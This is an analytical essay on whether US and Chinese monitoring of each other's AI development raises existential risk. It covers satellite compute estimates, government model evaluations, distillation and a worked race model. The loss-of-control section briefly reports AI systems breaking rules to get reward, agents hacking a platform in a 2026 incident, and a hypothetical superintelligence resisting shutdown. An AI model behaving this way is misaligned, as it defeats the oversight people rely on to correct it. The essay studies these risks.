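# Monitoring a rival's AI development: whether it raises existential risk, and how US–China competition affects the answer

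## What monitoring is, and how it could affect the risk of catastrophe

Monitoring a rival's AI development means finding out how advanced it is, without copying or interfering with it. States have long watched each other's missiles and warships, and the United States and China, the two leading AI developers, have reason to do the same with AI. Analysts disagree about whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Some argue that a state that learns its rival is close will hurry, skimp on safety or even attack. Others argue that states hurry mostly because they assume the worst about their rivals, and that two rivals could never agree to slow down unless each could see what the other was doing.

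### Frontier AI and its visible input

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term general-purpose AI for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering expert questions in science. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at any given time. Developers train these systems by running huge quantities of data through specialized chips until the systems perform well. The amount of calculation the chips can do is called computing power, or compute. Talent, data and methods matter as well, and Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent improvement comes from techniques applied after the initial training. According to *AI data centers*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, the chips fill warehouses that draw as much electricity as small cities. Computing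 power is therefore the main input that an outsider can see, since better methods aren't visible from the air.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Many researchers expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists.

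Governments care who develops advanced AI first because AI could speed up AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one. If this happened fast enough, in what the literature calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might become overwhelming. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. They doubt that AGI would provide one, but officials' belief that it would may be enough to influence how states behave.

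### The three dangers of a race

A race is a competition in which each side's speed depends on how fast it thinks the other is going. Rendall and colleagues argue that a US–China race to superintelligence would carry the dangers of being overtaken, war, and loss of control.

The simplest danger is being overtaken. At most one side can win, and it may not be the side that started the race, so a government that provokes its rival into competing may end up at that rival's mercy. Being overtaken mainly endangers the loser, but fear of it drives much of the behavior that produces the other two dangers.

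An AI race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that felt it was losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. A race would also make the balance of power harder to judge. Analysts can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments might each enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state might also attack preventively, using force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall and colleagues rather doubt this would happen, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and neither seems likely to start a war over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greater if it became clear that the other side's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A government would presumably learn that by monitoring.

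Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for doing what they want, but they largely do not know why it behaves as it does, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of loss of control in systems that knowingly break rules to get reward, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. The likelihood of this is very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

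A race makes loss of control more likely because building AGI carelessly is faster and easier than building it safely. Each side has less time for safety research, moves people and money away from it, and finds it harder to cooperate with the other on safety.

### Monitoring, theft, sabotage and verification

Monitoring can be unilateral, as when a state collects intelligence, buys satellite images or tests a rival's released models without permission. It can also be cooperative, as when both sides agree to declarations, inspections or notifications. Nuclear arms control used both. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes how Washington and Moscow got most of the information they needed through their own technical means, such as satellites, and from the 1980s added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. The Center for Arms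 Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that the exchanges under the New START treaty, which covered details such as the number of warheads on each deployed missile, gave both sides essential information they could not have got any other way.

To an outsider, theft, sabotage and verification all resemble monitoring, but their aims differ. A thief takes a rival's designs, methods or trained model to learn how the rival builds its AI. A saboteur wants to slow the rival down. Verification checks whether the rival is keeping a specific promise. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has judged treaty verification by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

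One data center can illustrate all of these. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia through satellite images, from land clearing in October 2023 to a third working building in August 2026. The analysts identify working buildings by details such as parked cars out front or the colored smears that spinning fans leave in the images.

The fans can also be used to estimate a site's computing power. Almost all the power that chips consume turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from features such as the number and width of its fans, multiplies it by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is the electrical power used by the computers inside, which is converted into computing power using a judgment about which chips the owner probably uses.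 For Horinger, this gives 170 megawatts and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its standard of comparison. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the largest American site at 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Horinger has roughly 18 percent of the American site's electrical power but only about 7 percent of its computing power. The gap between those figures comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the chips, which satellite images cannot show. The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outsiders often cannot find out who uses a site's chips, or for what.

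An American official who reads these numbers and updates an estimate of Chinese progress is only monitoring a rival. The image would be less useful to a thief because it doesn't show how Huawei designs chips or how anyone trains a model on them, though it does indicate which site is worth breaking into.

Satellite imagery of a data centre can also help an attacker target it. *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video on 3 April 2026 that zoomed in on satellite imagery of the site while a spokesman threatened to annihilate the region's American-linked technology infrastructure. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirates are now replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

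An inspector could use the same kind of picture. If Beijing had promised to keep Horinger below 200 megawatts, counting the fans would be a fair first check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using imagery this way, as one of several layers in verifying future AI agreements. But China cannot tell from a satellite passing overhead which of these purposes its owner intends.

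### The argument that monitoring is dangerous

The case against monitoring is a chain of four steps:

1. Monitoring changes what a state believes about its rival.
2. The new belief makes the state speed up, cut safety or attack.
3. That response raises the chance of disaster.
4. The disaster could be existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Monitoring is meant to change beliefs, so the first step is hard to deny in general, but it may be weaker for AI than for missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often inaccurate, and officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction may disregard what their analysts report.

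A hasty response could lead to disaster by trading safety for speed. We can only speculate about how much safety officials would give up, but Rendall and colleagues quote a disturbing comparison by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. During the Cold War, some people thought it was better to be dead than red, and officials who think that way about AI might accept a ten percent or greater risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

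The last step holds better for loss of control than for war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a US government program should manage its risks, defines existential risk more narrowly, as risk that humanity dies out or can never recover. Permanent rule by a superintelligence indifferent to human beings is existential almost by definition. A nuclear war between the United States and China could easily be catastrophic, but whether it would also be existential is a separate question that the argument needs to answer.

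### The argument that monitoring makes a race safer

Monitoring could also reduce the risk, because states that cannot see a rival's progress have to guess at it, and frightened people with an interest in bigger budgets tend to guess high. The usual example is American politicians' alarm over a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the bomb's less-than-cautious development largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project went ahead with its first test while accepting a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The proposal concludes that an American AGI program should spend heavily on finding out the true state of Chinese AI, and should keep the people who do this strictly apart from those building AGI, who would have a motive to exaggerate China's progress.

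Monitoring also lets each government check whether the other is holding back. Even if both thought the next step was too dangerous, each would hesitate to stop while the other might be continuing in secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on the START treaties, under which two states that deeply distrusted each other accepted intensive mutual monitoring, and suggests similar arrangements for frontier AI. In this argument, better information leads to calmer estimates and enforceable promises, which make the competition slower and more careful.

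This chain also has weak points. Accurate information calms a state only if its fears were exaggerated, and a rival may really be close. Restraint in AI is also harder to check than restraint in nuclear weapons. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out, a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one. Giving inspectors enough access to tell the difference may also let them steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes opening a US-led allied AI project to monitoring but refusing adversaries membership because of the risk of espionage and theft.

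### From belief to action

Both sides can accept that monitoring changes beliefs and that reckless haste is dangerous. They disagree about step 2, what a state does with what it has learned.

A government that holds one common view of the AI race will race no matter what monitoring reveals about its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, and it makes racing the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0.

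Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because a race endangers its winner too. They think racing might make sense if the rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. If they are right, beliefs about the rival matter a great deal, because good evidence that it is holding back would remove the main reason to race, while good evidence that it is racing might provide one. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a government's response also depends on how it sees AI. Governments that see AI as a winner-take-all game, in which second place means subordination, can be expected to race headlong. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary, if important, industry has much less reason to panic at a rival's progress.

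The effect of monitoring also depends on what it reveals and to whom. Horinger's 7 percent figure might reassure Washington and alarm Beijing. In at least one formal model of an AI race, competitors take more risk when they know each other's capabilities, so accurate information is not necessarily harmless.

Monitoring could have these effects even if it did not start the race. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in a technology industry that stands to gain from light regulation. If he is right, lobbying and politics did far more than intelligence to create the belief. Companies competing for customers would be in a hurry anyway. But even if the competition began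 for commercial reasons, an intelligence report can still prompt a president to start a crash program or order a strike. Assessing the effect of monitoring therefore means comparing the same competition with more and with less knowledge of the rival.

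## What the United States and China can see of each other's AI

American analysts can study Chinese data centers from space, read Chinese researchers' papers and run many of the best Chinese models on their own machines. Chinese analysts can do much the same, except that they cannot run the leading American models on their own machines, because those models stay on their owners' servers. Most analysts who worked from such evidence in 2026 put China between four and nine months behind. Their estimates cover only models that companies have released and are of little help in judging what either government wants AI for.

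### Chips, buildings and power

A count of a country's AI chips puts a rough ceiling on how much AI it can train. For China, the count starts with sales. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a House committee figures from the market research firm IDC (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Chinese-made chips had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market. Chan also cited plans to make 750,000 of Huawei's latest AI chip in 2026 and 500,000 chips from another Chinese maker, Cambricon. Actual output may fall short of these plans because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so more of their chips come out faulty.

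Sales figures and satellite images both miss the computing power that Chinese firms get by other routes. Chan names smuggled chips and data centers abroad among the likely reasons Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones. If a lab rents chips in a third country, a count of warehouses in Inner Mongolia won't include them. Renting chips abroad may be getting harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports curbs on overseas rental and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

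Capability also depends on how efficiently a lab uses its chips, and Chinese labs have had to be efficient. Chan describes models made of many specialized parts, only a few of which run for each fragment of text, and models that store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Judging Chinese AI by chip counts alone would probably make it seem further behind than it is.

Electricity figures, by contrast, tend to make people overestimate China's AI prospects. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which some people take as a sign that it will win. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that no amount of electricity makes up for missing chips and memory. Qian grants that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips.

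### Papers, patents and people

Chinese companies often publish a detailed technical report with a new model. Chan relies on these reports, and on research papers that American scientists take seriously, to argue that Chinese labs have made real advances of their own.

Counting authors by nationality is less useful, because many Chinese researchers work for American employers. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, but Qian puts their share of the top AI researchers in the United States at 35.7 percent in 2025. Patent applications appear too late to help much, since both countries normally publish them eighteen months after filing, which is longer than the gap between the two countries' models.

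Publications also cover less of the important work than they used to. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and should take 55 percent by late 2026. Post-training is the work done on a model after it has learned from a mass of general text. It depends on specialized data and practice tasks, which companies seldom publish.

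News about hiring is easy to misread. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People nonetheless cite the returns of Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, from the United States to China as evidence of a brain drain. Qian adds that leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Given what DeepSeek has built, though, a small staff is weak evidence that a lab lacks ability.

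### Tests of released models

The most direct way to judge a rival's AI is to use it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company's own service or an approved partner's.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models and compares them with American ones. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* connects this work to the AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House strategy that made assessing foreign AI an official aim. CAISI downloads the models and runs them on its own servers, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

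In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. It combined the results using a statistical method from school testing that gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models to estimate a single ability score for each.

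DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times those of DeepSeek's model. To estimate the time lag, CAISI matched DeepSeek's model with an American model at its level, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it included some unpublished ones. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97 and 100 percent. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or report only the tests on which their models do well, so I trust the unpublished tests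 more.

CAISI also evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability fell between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

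The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on cyber using a different method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber.

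Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and did better than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at writing software exploits, while the strongest American models did so in about 20. The two institutes did not estimate from these results how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

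### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's figure of four months measures how far open models trail the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. It compared the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

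The measured lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them, which is generous to open models. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 appeared on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 153.5, so on the best estimates Kimi was at least five months behind. But Kimi's plausible range ran from 148 to 159, and Epoch AI's rule treats that uncertainty in Kimi's favor. If an open model had to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months.

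Epoch AI found a larger gap over a longer period. Since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
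| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models and the overall frontier, general ability | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

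The choice of tests probably explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives CAISI's estimate of eight, though the match may be a coincidence. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers use outside companies that may run the Chinese models badly.

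The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day the follower releases a model and grows until the follower releases another, so an average over five months will differ from a figure taken at one launch.

Some headline figures measure differences in test scores, not time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. These percentages compare scores on LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A small difference in scores can accompany a long delay. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, even though it was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics.

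### Unreleased models and secret intelligence

None of these methods can assess a model that a company has kept private. Epoch AI warns that closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the American lead. The estimate could also overstate it. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos says Chinese labs may well have excellent private models, and calls it arrogant to assume otherwise. His warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence that such models exist.

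Spies might learn things that testers can't, for instance by intercepting messages or recruiting a lab's employee. The American National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024 ordered a review of intelligence priorities so that agencies would better detect foreign threats to the American AI industry, which mostly means guarding secrets. The AI Action Plan went further and called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Official documents describe the purpose of this work better than its results, and outsiders can't judge how much the agencies have found.

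Outsiders must also largely infer how China's intelligence services watch American laboratories. Much of what those services would want is public, including company spending, satellite imagery and research papers. Testing is harder for them than for CAISI, because they can't download the leading American models. Public versions also carry safeguards that block some dangerous requests. CAISI tested American models' cyber skills with the outer layer of these safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. A Chinese tester with an ordinary account would meet refusals and might underestimate the models' abilities.

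Washington can therefore compare Chinese models with American ones more accurately than Beijing can. Its advantage would shrink if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

### What China's government wants

Testing a model reveals nothing about its owner's plans. Two governments with equally good AI could have different aims, and a government that is behind could be trying hard to catch up or content to stay behind.

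Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and public services. He points to the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to spread AI through the economy. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a main target of a new $138 billion state-backed investment fund. Chan's account supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence.

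The behavior of Chinese companies fits this reading fairly well. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese firms also give away many of their best models, and a state that expected the leader in AI to dominate the world would probably not allow that.

Some evidence suggests that China may be seeking superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of building AGI, and China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI. Chan himself compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and a Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. But China would need those chips even if it only wanted to run its factories and hospitals on AI that Washington couldn't cut off, and Chan thinks American restrictions did much to speed up the program.

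The low spending is also ambiguous, because Chinese labs have less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Their restraint may reflect limited resources more than what they want, and Beijing might choose differently if the chips became available. On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence in 2026. But it is a much better guide to present policy than to what China would do with more computing power, and it cannot rule out a well-hidden project.

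According to Qian, analysts commonly mistake Chinese planning documents for records of what China has achieved. An official AI target is evidence of what China wants to achieve, which is often something other than superintelligence. An analyst who reads the target as proof of capability therefore misjudges both what China can do and what it is trying to do.

Chinese analysts can read many statements of American ambition in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Beijing could mistake such slogans and proposals for actual programs, the same mistake that Qian finds in Washington.

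### Where testing becomes copying

Testing a rival's model means sending it questions and recording the answers. A developer that then trains its own model on those answers is copying the rival's model, using a technique called distillation. The questions may look similar in both cases, and the company that receives them can't see how the answers are used. It has to tell testing from copying by signs such as the number of questions and whether the accounts are hiding who owns them.

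American companies say Chinese labs have distilled their models on a large scale. According to Chan, Anthropic published a report in 2026 that attributed distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that disguised where the questions came from. The American companies now share information to stop the campaigns.

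Chinese labs dispute the accusation, Ahmed notes. The companies making it have commercial reasons to, and they hold the account records that would settle the matter. But three companies have described the same pattern. Chan is generally wary of explaining Chinese progress by theft, yet he treats the campaigns as serious and wants them stopped. He denies that they account for most of what Chinese labs have achieved. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and the labs' published research contains real innovations.

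Distillation might also affect estimates of the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible reason for that model's poor results on the hardest exploits. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model refuses. If so, a distilled model could look close to the frontier on familiar tests but fall well short on the tasks that worry governments most.

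Measures against distillation would probably also make honest monitoring harder. A company that blocks suspicious Chinese accounts also shuts out Chinese testers who only want to know how good the model is, since they may have to conceal their identity in the same way.

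## The argument that knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

Washington and Beijing each know roughly how good the other's released AI models are, but more exact knowledge might make their race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, a much-cited short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), modeled a race to build the first powerful AI and concluded that the danger grows as the competitors learn more about each other's abilities and about their own.

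Later writers have described something similar in ordinary competition between AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies responding to a rival's breakthrough by rushing releases and shortening safety tests. The original argument is more precise, and simple enough to work through by hand.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Its value is random, with every number between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

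The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because the losers never build an AI.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − η if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η (e in the original paper) is the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

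The number μ determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. When μ is 4, two teams' capabilities differ by 1.33 points on average, so the weaker team often can't catch up even by abandoning every precaution. When μ is 0.5, the average difference is only 0.17, and a team can beat a much better one by being a little reckless.

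### How much care each team takes

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − η), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, sη. The price is that its own AI is now ε more likely to fail, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain, εsη/μ, equals the cost:

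s = μ/(ηn), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With private information, a team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team expects to lose, so it has little reason to worry about what would happen if it won, and it gambles. A strong team expects to win and takes more care. With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ, so lowering its safety by ε costs it εx/μ. The gain is larger than before, because stronger teams also spend more on safety, which bunches the scores together and lets a small cut overtake more rivals. Balancing the two gives s = x/(1 + η). For any number of teams the result is:

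s = x/(ηn − η + 1), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With public information, everybody knows everybody's capability, and all that matters is the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. The leader's safety level is:

s = Δ/η, or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

For example, suppose η is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing a little under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would be worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the follower would cut its safety and overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where overtaking and conceding are both worth 0.2 to the follower and it gains nothing by cutting further. In general, if the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower and conceding is worth (1 − η)s. The two are equal when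 s = Δ/η.

The leader in this example wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the teams were level, Δ would be zero and disaster would be certain. A leader that is ahead by η or more can be completely safe and still win.

### The risk of disaster

The overall risk is the average of 1 − s for the winning team across all the capabilities the teams could be randomly assigned. For two teams, the results are as follows.

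| What the teams know | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(2η), for μ below 2η | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)), for μ below 1 + η | (1 + η)²/(3μ²) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(3η), for μ below η | η/μ − η²/(3μ²) |

Putting in some numbers gives:

| μ | η | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
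| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Knowing nothing is the safest case in every row. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity (η) and μ. When enmity is at its maximum, the two are equally risky until μ reaches 1, and public information is riskier after that. When η is 0.5, public information is safer until μ reaches about 1.67. The paper's general statement that more knowledge means more danger is therefore too strong, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in noting that public information can be safer if enmity and μ are both low.

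At high μ, public information makes the race more dangerous than private information does. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, and the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². A team that knows everyone's capability takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ. At μ = 10 and η = 1, the risk is about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information.

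In the last row of the table, with low μ and moderate enmity, the teams' capabilities are never far apart. A team that can't see its rival's position has to allow for the possibility that the rival is just behind. If it could see that position, it would sometimes find that it has a comfortable lead, and a rival with only moderate enmity is fairly willing to let it win.

More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams, μ = 4 and η = 1, the three risks become 0.20, 0.33 and 0.45. This matters for the United States and China because it is unclear whether their competition has two teams or a dozen. Private information is an exception when μ is high, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

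### How much of the danger comes from watching a rival

Monitoring a rival corresponds to the step from private to public information. In the step from no information to private information, each team learns only its own capability, which requires no spying.

The paper's most striking comparison, between complete ignorance and complete knowledge, combines the effects of teams learning their own capability and learning their rival's. In the row with μ = 2, the risk rises from 0 to 0.42, but 0.33 of that comes from teams learning their own capability and only 0.08 from learning their rival's. Learning about the rival adds nothing when μ = 1, adds 0.15 when μ = 4 (more than learning their own capability does), and lowers the risk by 0.11 in the last row.

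The no-information case assumes that a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013 on the grounds that researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. That was reasonable then and may still be true of superintelligence, but companies now test their own models constantly and would be unlikely to agree to stop. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat the no-information case as a lower bound on what real states know. They compare private information to a world of well-kept state secrets, and public information to one in which espionage has made secrets impossible to keep.

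The United States and China are somewhere between the private and public cases, so better monitoring would move them only part of the way toward the public one. Washington can also test Chinese models more thoroughly than Beijing can test American ones. The race model has no case in which only one team can see its rival's position, so it doesn't directly cover unilateral monitoring, the most common kind.

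### Information hazards

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an example of an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Familiar information hazards involve an enemy who becomes stronger by learning something, such as the design of a weapon. The race model is different because nobody learns how to build anything, and the information harms even those who acquire it. The closest match in Bostrom's catalog is the "unveiling hazard," which he illustrates with insurance. People who don't know which of them will fall ill are willing to share the cost, but if they could all find out in advance, the healthy would drop out and the scheme would collapse.

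Before two racing teams know their capabilities, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by (1 − η/2). With μ = 2 and η = 1, that is 0.50 if neither will learn anything, 0.33 if each will learn only its own capability, and 0.29 if each will learn both. Both teams would therefore gain from a pact not to spy on each other. Governments would find such a pact hard to keep, because each could verify the other's compliance only by spying on it.

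Monitoring can also create a hazard regardless of the size of the gap. Bostrom points out that showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try to build it. A government that had dismissed superintelligence as fantasy might start a program after learning that its rival had nearly succeeded.

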